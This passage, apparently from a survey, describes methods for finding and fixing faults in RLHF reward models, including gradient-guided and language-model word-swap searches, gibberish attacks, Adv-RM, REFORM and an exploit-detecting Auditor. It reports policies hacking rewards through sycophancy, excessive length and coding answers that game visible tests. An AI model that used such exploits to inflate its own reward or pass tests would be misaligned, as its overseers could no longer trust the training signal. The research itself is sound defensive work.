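All five models were also sycophantic. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leaderboard's top model did so in 31%.

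Two of the reported biases were new. The order of the options affected the models' choices, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. Scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. This correlation was weak on average, at around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

The team reduced some of these biases (length, hedging and position) without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and removed it. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

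The method did not work for sycophancy, because making a model less likely to agree with wrong suggestions also made it less likely to agree with correct ones. Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers, so the biases may be larger or smaller in open-ended conversation.

### The limits of a fixed list of rewrites

Some apparent failures come from faults in the rewrite. One of reWordBench's changes converts text to speech and back. In a published example, it turned the chosen answer, "Dolphin and shark", into "Dolphin in Shark". The rejected answer listed sharks, whales and dolphins, and the only change to it was that "sharks" became "sharps". After these changes, a person might well prefer the rejected answer.

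Wu and colleagues discarded some automatic rewrites that strayed too far from the original and checked a small number by hand, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the rewrites mean the same as the originals. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content that makes an answer good.

Tiwari and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly. GPT-4o compared each rewrite with the original, and people then reviewed every case where the score moved by more than 0.5. This human review could catch faulty rewrites that made the reward model look less robust than it is, but not rewrites that changed the meaning while the score stayed the same.

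The outcome also depends on how the answers in each pair differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' preferences held after paraphrasing. The two answers in each of its pairs share much of their wording and differ mainly in whether they meet one user's stated requirements, a difference that paraphrasing preserves. When answers differ mostly in style, paraphrasing may remove the feature the reward model relied on.

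A fixed list of changes also cannot cover every possible fault, so it will find a model's worst weakness only if someone happened to include a change that exposes it. Wu and colleagues did not tailor their changes to a particular reward model, and they expected changes learned against one model to cause larger drops. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* takes a step in that direction by using the model's gradients to choose which words to rewrite.

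A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a single well-checked failure proves that a fault exists, while a pass covers only the listed changes on answers like those in the test set. For example, Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing ordinary mathematical solutions lowered the average score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by only 0.02. But when they trained a policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and rephrased the solutions that this policy wrote, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472.

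The policy had averaged 0.246 before training, so about 43% of its gain disappeared when the wording changed. The smaller reward model may simply have been more fragile than the larger one. But the policy also had a whole training run to find phrasing that its reward model overrated, and ordinary solutions would seldom contain that phrasing.

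## Searching for edits that overturn a preference

A tester can use the reward model's scores to search for a failure instead of applying a fixed list of rewrites. The tester starts with a preference pair that the reward model ranks correctly, edits the rejected answer in small steps, and keeps the edits that raise its score. The search stops when the rejected answer outscores the chosen one. If the edited answer is still worse than the chosen one, the two form an adversarial preference pair.

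In the tap example, the dangerous answer ("Turn off the water after you unscrew the tap") scores 0.9 and the safe one 1.2. Suppose a tester tries three word swaps on the dangerous answer. Replacing "unscrew" with "remove" raises its score to 1.1, replacing "water" with "supply" raises it to 1.0, and replacing "Turn" with "Shut" lowers it to 0.4. The tester keeps the two improved versions and tries further swaps on each. In this second step, the search finds "Turn off the supply after you remove the tap", which would still flood the kitchen but scores 1.3, higher than the safe answer.

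A text of W words with T possible substitutes each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For 100 words with 10 substitutes each, that is about 10^104, which is too many to try. A greedy search keeps only the best version at each step, so it can miss two edits that work together if neither helps much alone. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best versions and extending all of them.

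### Three sources of edits

The simplest method is to try random edits. The tester inserts, deletes or swaps random characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps random words, and scores the results. This requires only the reward model's scores, but it wastes many trials.

Gradient-guided swaps waste fewer. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Applied to a reward model, the estimate for replacing token a with token b at position i is

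estimated change in score = g(i, b) − g(i, a)

where g(i, b) is the gradient of the score with respect to the presence of token b at position i. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives all these values. For an answer of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that covers about 20 million swaps. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which is only roughly true, so the tester still has to score the most promising swaps. Computing the gradient requires the reward model's weights.

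Ebrahimi and colleagues originally attacked a news classifier that read individual characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

A masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, can also propose swaps. Its suggestions fit the surrounding text, so the edited answer stays more readable. The tester has to run this second model, but needs only scores from the reward model under test.

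A replacement word can fit the context and still change the meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which used this method against text classifiers, notes that "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat", and that the masked model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. So for some tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

### Attacking a reward model before and after adversarial training

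Tamber and colleagues ran all three searches on reward models with 3 billion parameters. They used prompts from RewardBench 2 that have one chosen answer and three rejected ones. They removed any prompt on which one of the tested models already preferred a rejected answer, then sampled 100 of the rest. Each search therefore made 300 attempts per model, all starting from a correct ranking.

The beam search kept 16 versions of an answer and tried 16 edits on each, so it scored 256 candidates per step. The next 16 versions could include up to eight from the previous step. An attempt ended when the rejected answer outscored the chosen one, or after 512 steps and about 131,000 scored candidates.

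The filter gives every model the same task, but it also biases the sample towards easy pairs. Adding a weaker model to the comparison would remove more prompts and could change every model's result, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

The base model had ordinary training on preference pairs. A second model, the combined one, also trained on simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts in the embeddings. For the three kinds of text edit, the team added a penalty to the loss whenever the altered answer scored higher than the original:

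penalty = w × max(0, R(y′) − R(y))²

Here y is the original answer, y′ is the altered one, and w sets the strength of the training. Each altered answer contained only one edit, while the test allowed hundreds.

| Attack | Success rate, base | Success rate, combined | Mean steps, base | Mean steps, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 97.9 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 93.8 | 272 |
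| Language-model swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 48.6 | 83.1 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | n/a | n/a |

Access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage. On the base model, language-model swaps succeeded more often than gradient-guided ones and took about half as many steps. The combined model had been trained against every search except language-model swaps, and their success rate was barely lower on it than on the base model. They did take about 70% more steps, so training against the other searches gave some protection.

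Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs would not have revealed these differences. Averaged over two benchmarks, it was 63.3% for the base model and 62.9% for the combined one.

The team picked the inserted sentences at random instead of searching for effective ones, so the low success rates do not show that this attack is weak. An insertion counts as a success if it raises the chosen answer's score at all. If each sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of doing so, an attacker who tried 100 of them would succeed about 91% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the successes are likely to cluster on certain answers.

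### Some edits may improve the answer

No judge checks that the rejected answer is still worse after the edits. In one published example, a user asks how to build a generator of racial slurs. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected one gives instructions. The team edited only the last part of the instructions, and after 195 language-model swaps the reward model scored the instructions above the refusal. By then, the closing lines said that the guide was only for discussion and that generating racist content was illegal.

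The answer still contained the earlier instructions, so the reward model should not have preferred it to a refusal. But the edits had made the text more like a refusal, so part of the increase in score was arguably deserved. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a separate test of single edits, where some of the language-model swaps that raised scores may have been valid.

Checking against a gold reward can greatly change the result. When Bukharin and colleagues required a gold reward model to disagree with the ranking, synonym swaps succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts, and on none under a stricter rule. Their attack and reward models differed from those of Tamber and colleagues, so this does not show how many of the latter's successes would pass such a check. A tester could find out by having people compare a sample of the edited answers with the chosen ones.

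### Why the success rate depends on the budget

The same example took 4,295 simple edits to overturn, far more than the 512 steps allowed in the main test, so a ranking that survives all 512 steps could still be overturned by a longer search.

Tamber and colleagues measured how the search budget affects attacks on retrievers, which are models that find passages relevant to a query. They attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained strongly against simple edits, first with a small search and then with one that could score 16 times as many candidates.

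| Search budget | Success rate, ordinary retriever | Success rate, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, up to 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 candidates per step, up to 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

More than three quarters of the attacks on the trained retriever succeed with the larger search, although the training seems to have solved most of the problem with the small one.

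The query budget can also change which attack looks best. In tests on text classifiers, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words by importance and replacing them in that order often worked well with few queries. On film and business reviews, slower greedy and beam searches overtook this method as the budget grew.

The success rate also depends on which edits are permitted. On business reviews, the same beam search fooled a classifier 42.7% of the time with one set of substitute words and similarity rules, and 95.6% of the time with another. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the search method, the permitted edits and the budget.

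Even with the same number of queries, searches can use different amounts of compute, because a gradient-guided step needs a backward pass and the other searches do not. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) addresses this in tests of language models' safeguards by plotting the risk of a successful attack against the compute used. It also found that gradient-guided attacks developed on one model can work on another, so withholding a model's weights does not fully protect it.

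More computing power may favour the attacker for some time. Howe and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that scaling up attacks outpaced adversarial training for every model they studied, but they think larger adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

When most attacks succeed, the number of steps needed is more informative than the success rate. Language-model swaps overturned 99.3% of rankings for the base model and 97.0% for the combined model, but the mean number of steps was 48.6 for the base model and 83.1 for the combined model. Recording the steps also lets a reader work out the success rate for a lower step limit.

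### How to count failed searches

A mean number of steps requires a rule for attempts that never succeed. Tamber and colleagues count each of them as 512 steps. If s is the success rate and m is the mean among successful attempts, the reported mean is

reported mean = s × m + (1 − s) × 512

For gradient-guided swaps on the base model, 14 of the 300 attempts failed. The successful attempts took about 73 steps on average, compared with the reported average of 93.8, which counts each failure as 512 steps. On the combined model, 106 attempts failed, and the successful ones averaged about 141 steps, compared with the reported 272. Failed attempts account for two thirds of the combined model's total steps.

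The reported mean number of steps needed to overturn a ranking is 2.9 times as high for the combined model as for the base model. It is 1.9 times as high when only successful attempts are counted.

Both ratios have faults. The reported means depend on where the tester sets the step limit. If the limit had been 1,024 and none of the failed attempts had succeeded in the extra steps, the means would have been about 118 and 453, a ratio of 3.8. The means among successful attempts leave out the pairs that were hardest to overturn, and far more of them for the combined model, which makes it look weaker than it is.

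The median avoids both problems here. More than half of the attempts succeeded on each model, so the median would be the same however the tester counted the failures. A curve showing the share of rankings overturned after each number of steps would be even better.

The results table's caption describes the average as the number of steps for a successful attack, but according to the text, failures are included and count as 512 steps. The numbers fit the text, because the means rise steeply as success rates fall. A reader who relied on the caption would think successful gradient-guided attacks on the combined model took 272 steps on average, almost twice the real figure.

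### Does protection against one attack carry over to others?

Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models against one kind of change at a time. The table gives the mean number of steps for each search, counting failures as 512, and the success rate for inserted sentences. All the trained models in the table had medium-strength training.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
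|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base) | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04% |
| Small embedding shifts | 148 | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61.3 | 2.23% |

Training on simple edits protected well against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa, but neither did much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness and also made all three searches harder. This benefit may be specific to reward models, since in rerankers, which reorder search results, the same training lowered the mean number of steps for gradient-guided swaps from 61.8 to 52.4.

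Paraphrase training gave the least protection overall, although similar training had helped against fixed rewrites in the reWordBench experiments. Stability under fixed rewrites evidently does little to protect a reward model against a search for its weaknesses.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had found much weaker transfer in their news classifier. Gradient-guided attacks on it succeeded 98.2% of the time before adversarial training, 95.6% after training on random character changes, and 69.3% after training on gradient-guided changes.

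The strongest gradient-guided training lowered success rates below the combined model's for all three searches, to 30.3% for simple edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for language-model swaps. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost the same as the combined model's, at 62.8%. The combined model was much better only against inserted sentences, where the strongly trained model's rate was 1.04%. Combining attacks in training broadened the protection, but the strength of the training mattered more for the three searches.

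Factors other than adversarial training also affect these results. Tamber and colleagues tested three public Skywork reward models, which learned from 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps needed an average of 230 steps on the 1-billion-parameter model, 308 on the 3-billion one and 166 on the 8-billion one. The 3-billion model was more robust than the combined model, which took an average of 272 steps, although both started from the same language model. Size does not guarantee robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* likewise found that larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

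### Would a policy ever write such text?

The main objection to these tests is that a heavily edited answer may look nothing like what a policy would write. Tamber and colleagues say that simple edits and gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers a policy samples, and a policy that starts out fluent will almost never sample a long string of scrambled words. So a reward model could overrate such strings without affecting training.

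In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack a leading Skywork reward model, but passed its output through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary, so the reward model received only gibberish. After training, the gibberish scored 43.8 on average, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts scored 17.5.

This proves that the reward model has severe faults, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would reach them. Before training, the scrambled text had an average reward of −18.2, and random tokens averaged −3.4. An ordinary policy that began to drift into gibberish would usually lose reward, and training would push it back. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty, which would otherwise have discouraged such drift.

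Policies trained for too long often show milder faults. Bukharin and colleagues found that their overtrained policies often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. A search can also miss a fault that training quickly exposes. For example, the mathematical reward model resisted optimized tokens but gave full marks to a single empty sentence.

Supporters of search attacks can reply that the results are still comparable between reward models. The test uses the same prompts, starting answers, search method and budget for every model, and the result does not depend on a policy's learning rate or KL penalty. The test also needs fairly little compute. The gradient-guided search, the most compute-intensive of the three, took about 24 hours on one GPU for each 3-billion-parameter model.

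The comparison is less reliable if it uses only one kind of search. A reward model may resist gradient-guided swaps only because its gradients poorly predict the swaps' effects, and a search without gradients would reveal this.

Some of the text that these searches find is ordinary. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized tokens against their smallest mathematical reward model, they mostly found formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which a policy could easily learn to overuse. Language-model swaps also leave fairly readable text, so of the three searches they probably come closest to what a policy might write. The combined training helped least against these swaps.

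## Training a model to write adversarial preference pairs

A tester can train a language model to write whole answers that the reward model overrates. An edit search needs an existing answer to start from and has to begin again for every prompt, but the trained attacker can write a bad, high-scoring answer to a new prompt straight away.

An attacker trained only on the reward model's score can get a high score by writing good answers, so it also needs a signal that an answer is bad. People cannot read every answer the attacker samples. Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, gets this signal from a second reward model. The attacker gets the highest reward for answers that the reward model under test (the target) scores above a threshold and the second model scores very low.

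### The attacker's reward

Let R(y) be the target's score for answer y and R₂(y) the comparison model's score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest objective would be to maximize the disagreement between them. But if one model scores an excellent answer at 1 and the other at 4, they disagree strongly even though both rate it above average. Bukharin and colleagues therefore subtract the comparison model's score and give it a heavy weight:

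maximize the average of R(y) − λR₂(y), subject to R(y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to prompt x. The team tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so they turn the constraint into a penalty:

reward = R(y) − λR₂(y) if R(y) > T(x)

reward = R(y) − C otherwise

The constant C is meant to make an answer below the threshold always earn less than one above it. The paper's appendix sets C to −25, but subtracting −25 would add 25 points to the reward. The value makes sense only if C is added, which gives R(y) − 25.

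In the tap example, suppose λ is 10 and the starting model gives the safe answer (1.2) and the dangerous one (0.9) equally often, so the threshold is 1.05. The comparison model's scores are invented.

| Answer | Target | Comparison model | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the water after you unscrew the tap. This is the safest method. | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 + 20 = 21.5 |
| Turn off the water before you unscrew the tap. | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 − 10 = −8.8 |
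| Turn off the water after you unscrew the tap. | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.9 − 25 = −24.1 |

The attacker learns to add the false assurance. If C were subtracted as printed, the last answer would earn the most of the three, 25.9, and the attacker would learn to write answers that the target already scores low.

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and writes four answers to each prompt. The learning algorithm, RLOO, compares the reward for each answer with the average for the other three. From all the answers written during training, the team keeps those that pass a filter:

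R(y) > T(x) and z > 1.96

z is the number of standard deviations by which R(y) − λR₂(y) exceeds its average for the starting model's answers. If that average is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the false assurance has a z of 21.5/9, or about 2.4, and passes the filter. With λ at 10, the comparison model's score largely determines z, so the filter mainly selects answers that the comparison model rates far below normal.

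The team completes each preference pair by marking the adversarial answer as rejected and one of the starting model's better-scoring answers as chosen. They use these pairs both to test the target and to retrain it.

### Standard and strict success

The comparison model guides the attack, but the gold reward determines whether it succeeded. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target and the gold reward rank the two answers in opposite orders. Similar answers can meet this criterion by chance, so the team added a strict one for experiments in which a reward model supplies the gold reward. Under the strict criterion, the adversarial answer must score above the starting model's average on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average on the gold reward.

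Bukharin and colleagues describe this as the bottom 5% of the starting model's answers. If gold scores are normally distributed, it is the bottom 2.5%, because the 5% figure includes both tails.

### Results with a simulated gold reward

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much larger reward model, in place of human judgment. The team used it to relabel a set of preference pairs, then trained the target and comparison models on those labels. These two models differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training data. The table gives success rates on test prompts.

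| Attack | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary over-training | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |

The over-trained policy was trained only on the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. The style attack rewrote answers in styles such as Shakespearean English or Biblical prose.

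Adv-RM beat word substitution with fewer attempts. It wrote four answers per prompt, and the team kept the one with the largest disagreement, while word substitution had at least 50 attempts. But the experiment used only 128 prompts, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

The setup also favours Adv-RM. The comparison model learned from the gold reward model's labels, so an answer it scores very low will probably get a low gold score too. Outside a simulation, the comparison model and human judges may agree less often.

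The team also removed parts of the method to test which mattered. On training prompts, the full method met the strict criterion 92.91% of the time. The rate was 73.27% without the filter, 16.41% with equal weights for the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold. With equal weights, an attacker can get as much reward by raising the target's score as by lowering the comparison model's, so the answer need not be bad. Without the threshold, it can write answers that both models score low, which do not fool the target.

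### Attacks on leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. They used an in-house NVIDIA model as the comparison model for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which in turn was the comparison model for the other two.

Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also judged pairs for 128 prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

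| Target | Weakness found | Human verdict | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

These faults resemble what a policy might write more than a long string of scrambled words does. But an ordinary policy gets no reward for a low score from a comparison model, so training is less likely to lead it to these faults. When the team over-trained policies against the same three reward models, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs as successful attacks.

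A success rate near 100% suggests that a reward model has at least one broadly usable fault, but it does not measure how many faults there are. An attacker that has learned to earn a high score by repeating the prompt can use the same trick on every prompt. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that Adv-RM's answers are not very diverse, which would explain why adding too many of them to a reward model's training data made the resulting policies worse.

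The faults were also largely specific to each reward model. The team found that attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A tester therefore has to train a new attacker for each reward model, which takes about as long as an ordinary policy run.

### How much the judge matters

Sampling error cannot explain the range from 24% to 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, since the standard errors are only about 4 and 5 points. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may fool the judge models too. Gibberish in a long answer is easy to miss, and Llama 405B and this target are both Llama models, so they may miss some of the same flaws. The rule about order lowers the rate further, because an attack counts as failed if a judge's preference changes when the answers are swapped.

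The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between reward models. With Llama 405B as judge, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model looks more than three times as vulnerable as the 70-billion-parameter one. With human judges, it looks slightly less vulnerable, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Judge models can also overstate success, so their figures are not a safe lower bound on the human ones. When the team used word substitution against the Skywork model, people counted about 20% of the attacks as successful, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56%, and Llama 405B counted 2%. Testers who rely on a judge model should have people check a sample of its verdicts, ideally for every reward model they compare, because Llama 405B agreed closely with people on two of the targets but was far off on the third.

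### When disagreement signals a bad answer

Adv-RM assumes that answers on which reward models disagree are likely to be bad. In the simulated setup, this was true only when the disagreement was large. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward among the starting model's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, so greater disagreement there usually meant a worse answer.

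The likely reason is that two reward models trained on the same pairs give similar scores to ordinary answers. The small remaining differences come from accidents unrelated to quality, such as the order of the training data. Neither model has learned how to score answers very unlike the training data, so their scores for those answers can differ widely. Most of the strange answers an attacker writes are also bad.

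However, two reward models could also disagree about an answer that is unusual because it is original and excellent. The correlation of −0.70 comes from an attacker trained to write answers with low comparison scores, so it may not hold for large disagreements in general. Bukharin and colleagues conclude from the other figure that a penalty for disagreement during ordinary RLHF may mostly add noise.

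*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also trains a pair of policies to cause disagreement among a group of preference models. On held-out prompts, training raised the average variance among the group from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The share of comparisons above a high-disagreement threshold rose from 10% to 33.7%, and the share above a much stricter threshold rose from 1% to 11.2%. The paper calls these comparisons candidates, which is appropriate because disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one.

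### Errors that the reward models share

Adv-RM can miss an obvious weakness if both reward models have it, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. When both models overrate the same bad answer, they do not disagree about it. Suppose the comparison model also overrates the false assurance about the tap and scores it 1.4. The attacker's reward then falls from 21.5 to 1.5 − 14, or −12.5, and training steers the attacker away from the fault.

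Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the problem by splitting each score into three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + the model's own error

In the simplest case, the errors are independent of one another, and every model's own error has the same variance. For J models,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of own errors

variance of the average score's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own errors)/J

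Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. It doesn't measure error that the models share, so a pair with low disagreement can have a less accurate average score than a pair with high disagreement. If two models have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.2 each, their expected disagreement is 0.1, but the error variance of their average score is 1.1. If two other models have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1 each, their expected disagreement rises to 0.5, but the error variance of their average falls to 0.5.

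Adding more reward models or analysing their scores more carefully cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose the true quality of every answer with a safety assurance were one point lower and the shared error one point higher. Every score would stay the same, so nobody could tell from the scores which case was true. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside evidence of quality or extra assumptions.

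The outside evidence also has errors. If a tester compares every reward model with the same judge, and that judge makes random mistakes, the mistakes look like an error that all the reward models share. A tester who uses two judges whose mistakes are unrelated can separate the judges' errors from the reward models'. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of evidence, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge model, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

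A tester can reduce shared errors by choosing a comparison model with different training data and a different design. The two models in the simulated experiment differed only in their random seeds.

### Attacks without a comparison model

Restricting what the attacker can submit is another way to ensure that an answer is bad. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues scrambles the attacker's output, so it needs no comparison model. It uses only the target's scores, not its weights. After training, all 800 test answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

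They also tried a version without random scrambling. The attacker and the reward model used different vocabularies, so the attacker's token numbers decoded to unrelated text in the reward model's vocabulary. This version succeeded 97.6% of the time. The two versions succeeded 92.9% and 97.9% of the time against a second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama.

These high rates hardly depend on a judge, since anyone can see that the text is gibberish. The restriction also rules out the readable faults that a policy is more likely to learn. Length mattered too, at least in the version without random scrambling. The gibberish scored well below GPT-5's average when the team cut it to 1,792 tokens or fewer, but the score jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, so a test limited to 1,792 tokens would have missed this fault.

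### REFORM: steering an answer word by word

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that generates readable failures without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. REFORM uses the target reward model's scores to steer a language model as it writes.

To create a good answer with a low score, they start with a policy that follows the preferences in the dataset. At each position, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each token added, and REFORM picks the token with the lowest value of

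R(answer so far + token) − α × log(probability of the token)

The probability term keeps the text fluent. Suppose one token would give a score of 0.6 and has a probability of 0.5, while another would give 0.2 and has a probability of 0.05. REFORM picks the token with the lower value. With α at 0.1, the values are about 0.67 and 0.50, so it picks the rarer token. With α at 0.5, they are about 0.95 and 1.70, so it picks the common one. The 2025 text has a plus sign before this term, which would favour unlikely tokens, but Pathmanathan and Huang use a minus sign in a later workshop version.

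REFORM reverses the process to create a bad answer with a high score. A policy trained on flipped preferences proposes the tokens, and REFORM favours those with high scores. The attack succeeds if the altered good answer scores below the original rejected answer, or if the altered bad answer scores above the original chosen one.

Adv-RM does not cover the first kind of failure, in which a reward model underrates good answers. This failure is not exploitable in the same way, but it discourages a policy from giving good answers. In one published example, the prompt asks how to attack a financial institution's computers. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and random capitals, which scored −1.2. The rejected answer, which describes how to carry out the attack, scored 2.1. A person might mark the refusal down for its spelling, but in a safety dataset it should still rank above instructions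 for a crime.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. The dataset's chosen answer described an attack too, so the refusal wasn't a variant of it. REFORM relies on the policy to write variants of good answers that are still good and variants of bad answers that are still bad. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check this for the test examples, but they retrained on the generated answers without collecting new human labels.

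REFORM was better at finding underrated good answers than either random changes or a language model instructed to alter particular attributes of an answer, and about as good at finding overrated bad ones. Letting the policy propose ten or more tokens found more overrated answers but made the text less readable. Without instructions to look for one, REFORM also found a weakness to mixed languages in a Qwen reward model, which it did not find in a Mistral one.

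For retraining, the team chose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they consider the most influential, and generated variants of both answers in each pair. This enlarged the datasets by about 10%. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. The tests in the earlier version added padding, capitals, repetition and misspellings. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Retraining from scratch on the combined data was essential, because when the team fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

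### Adversarial Reward Auditing: an exploit finder and a detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison model with a detector that learns during the attack. A policy called the Hacker looks for answers that a frozen reward model scores highly. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, instead of its score, to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine.

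The Hacker maximizes

R(y) + 0.5 × log A(y) − 0.1 × KL divergence from the starting model

where A(y) is the Auditor's probability. An answer that scores 2 and has a 90% probability of being genuine earns about 1.95 before the KL penalty. If the probability is only 5%, it earns about 0.5. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognize, and the Auditor then trains on them.

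The Auditor also needs examples with the right labels, because some high-scoring Hacker answers are good. Its genuine examples are chosen answers from the preference data. To select the exploits, the team multiplies two quantities:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the chosen answer, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in the reward model's activations, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one. It is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the tap example, the reward model scores the false assurance 1.5, the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.9, so G is 1. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.8. A better answer with the same reward but a C of 0.9 would have a suspicion score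 of 0.1.

The team tested three known exploits: sycophancy, excessive length, and coding answers that game the visible tests. The Hacker's yield of verified exploits was 0.71, but it fell to 0.44 when the Hacker's reward was the score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability. That formula also gives good answers a high reward, so it pushed the Hacker towards writing them. Adv-RM avoids the same problem by weighting the comparison model heavily.

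The Auditor separated genuine answers from exploits with an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rate a random genuine answer above a random exploit about 82% of the time. In a separate test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about exploits that its score did not reflect.

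Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during RLHF. They compared this with two ways of retraining the reward model, one on Adv-RM's answers and one on the Hacker's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Test-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
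| Retraining on Adv-RM's answers | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor-guided RLHF | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. If both models learned from pairs that favoured agreement with the user, both will overrate sycophantic answers, leaving little disagreement for Adv-RM to exploit. This fits Afrin and Shihab's analysis, but the evidence is indirect. The differences between the two retrained reward models are modest, and Beigi and colleagues did not measure how often the two models in their Adv-RM comparison shared an error. Retraining on Adv-RM's answers also left the policy slightly more helpful, with a score of 72.8 against 70.4 for the Hacker's answers.

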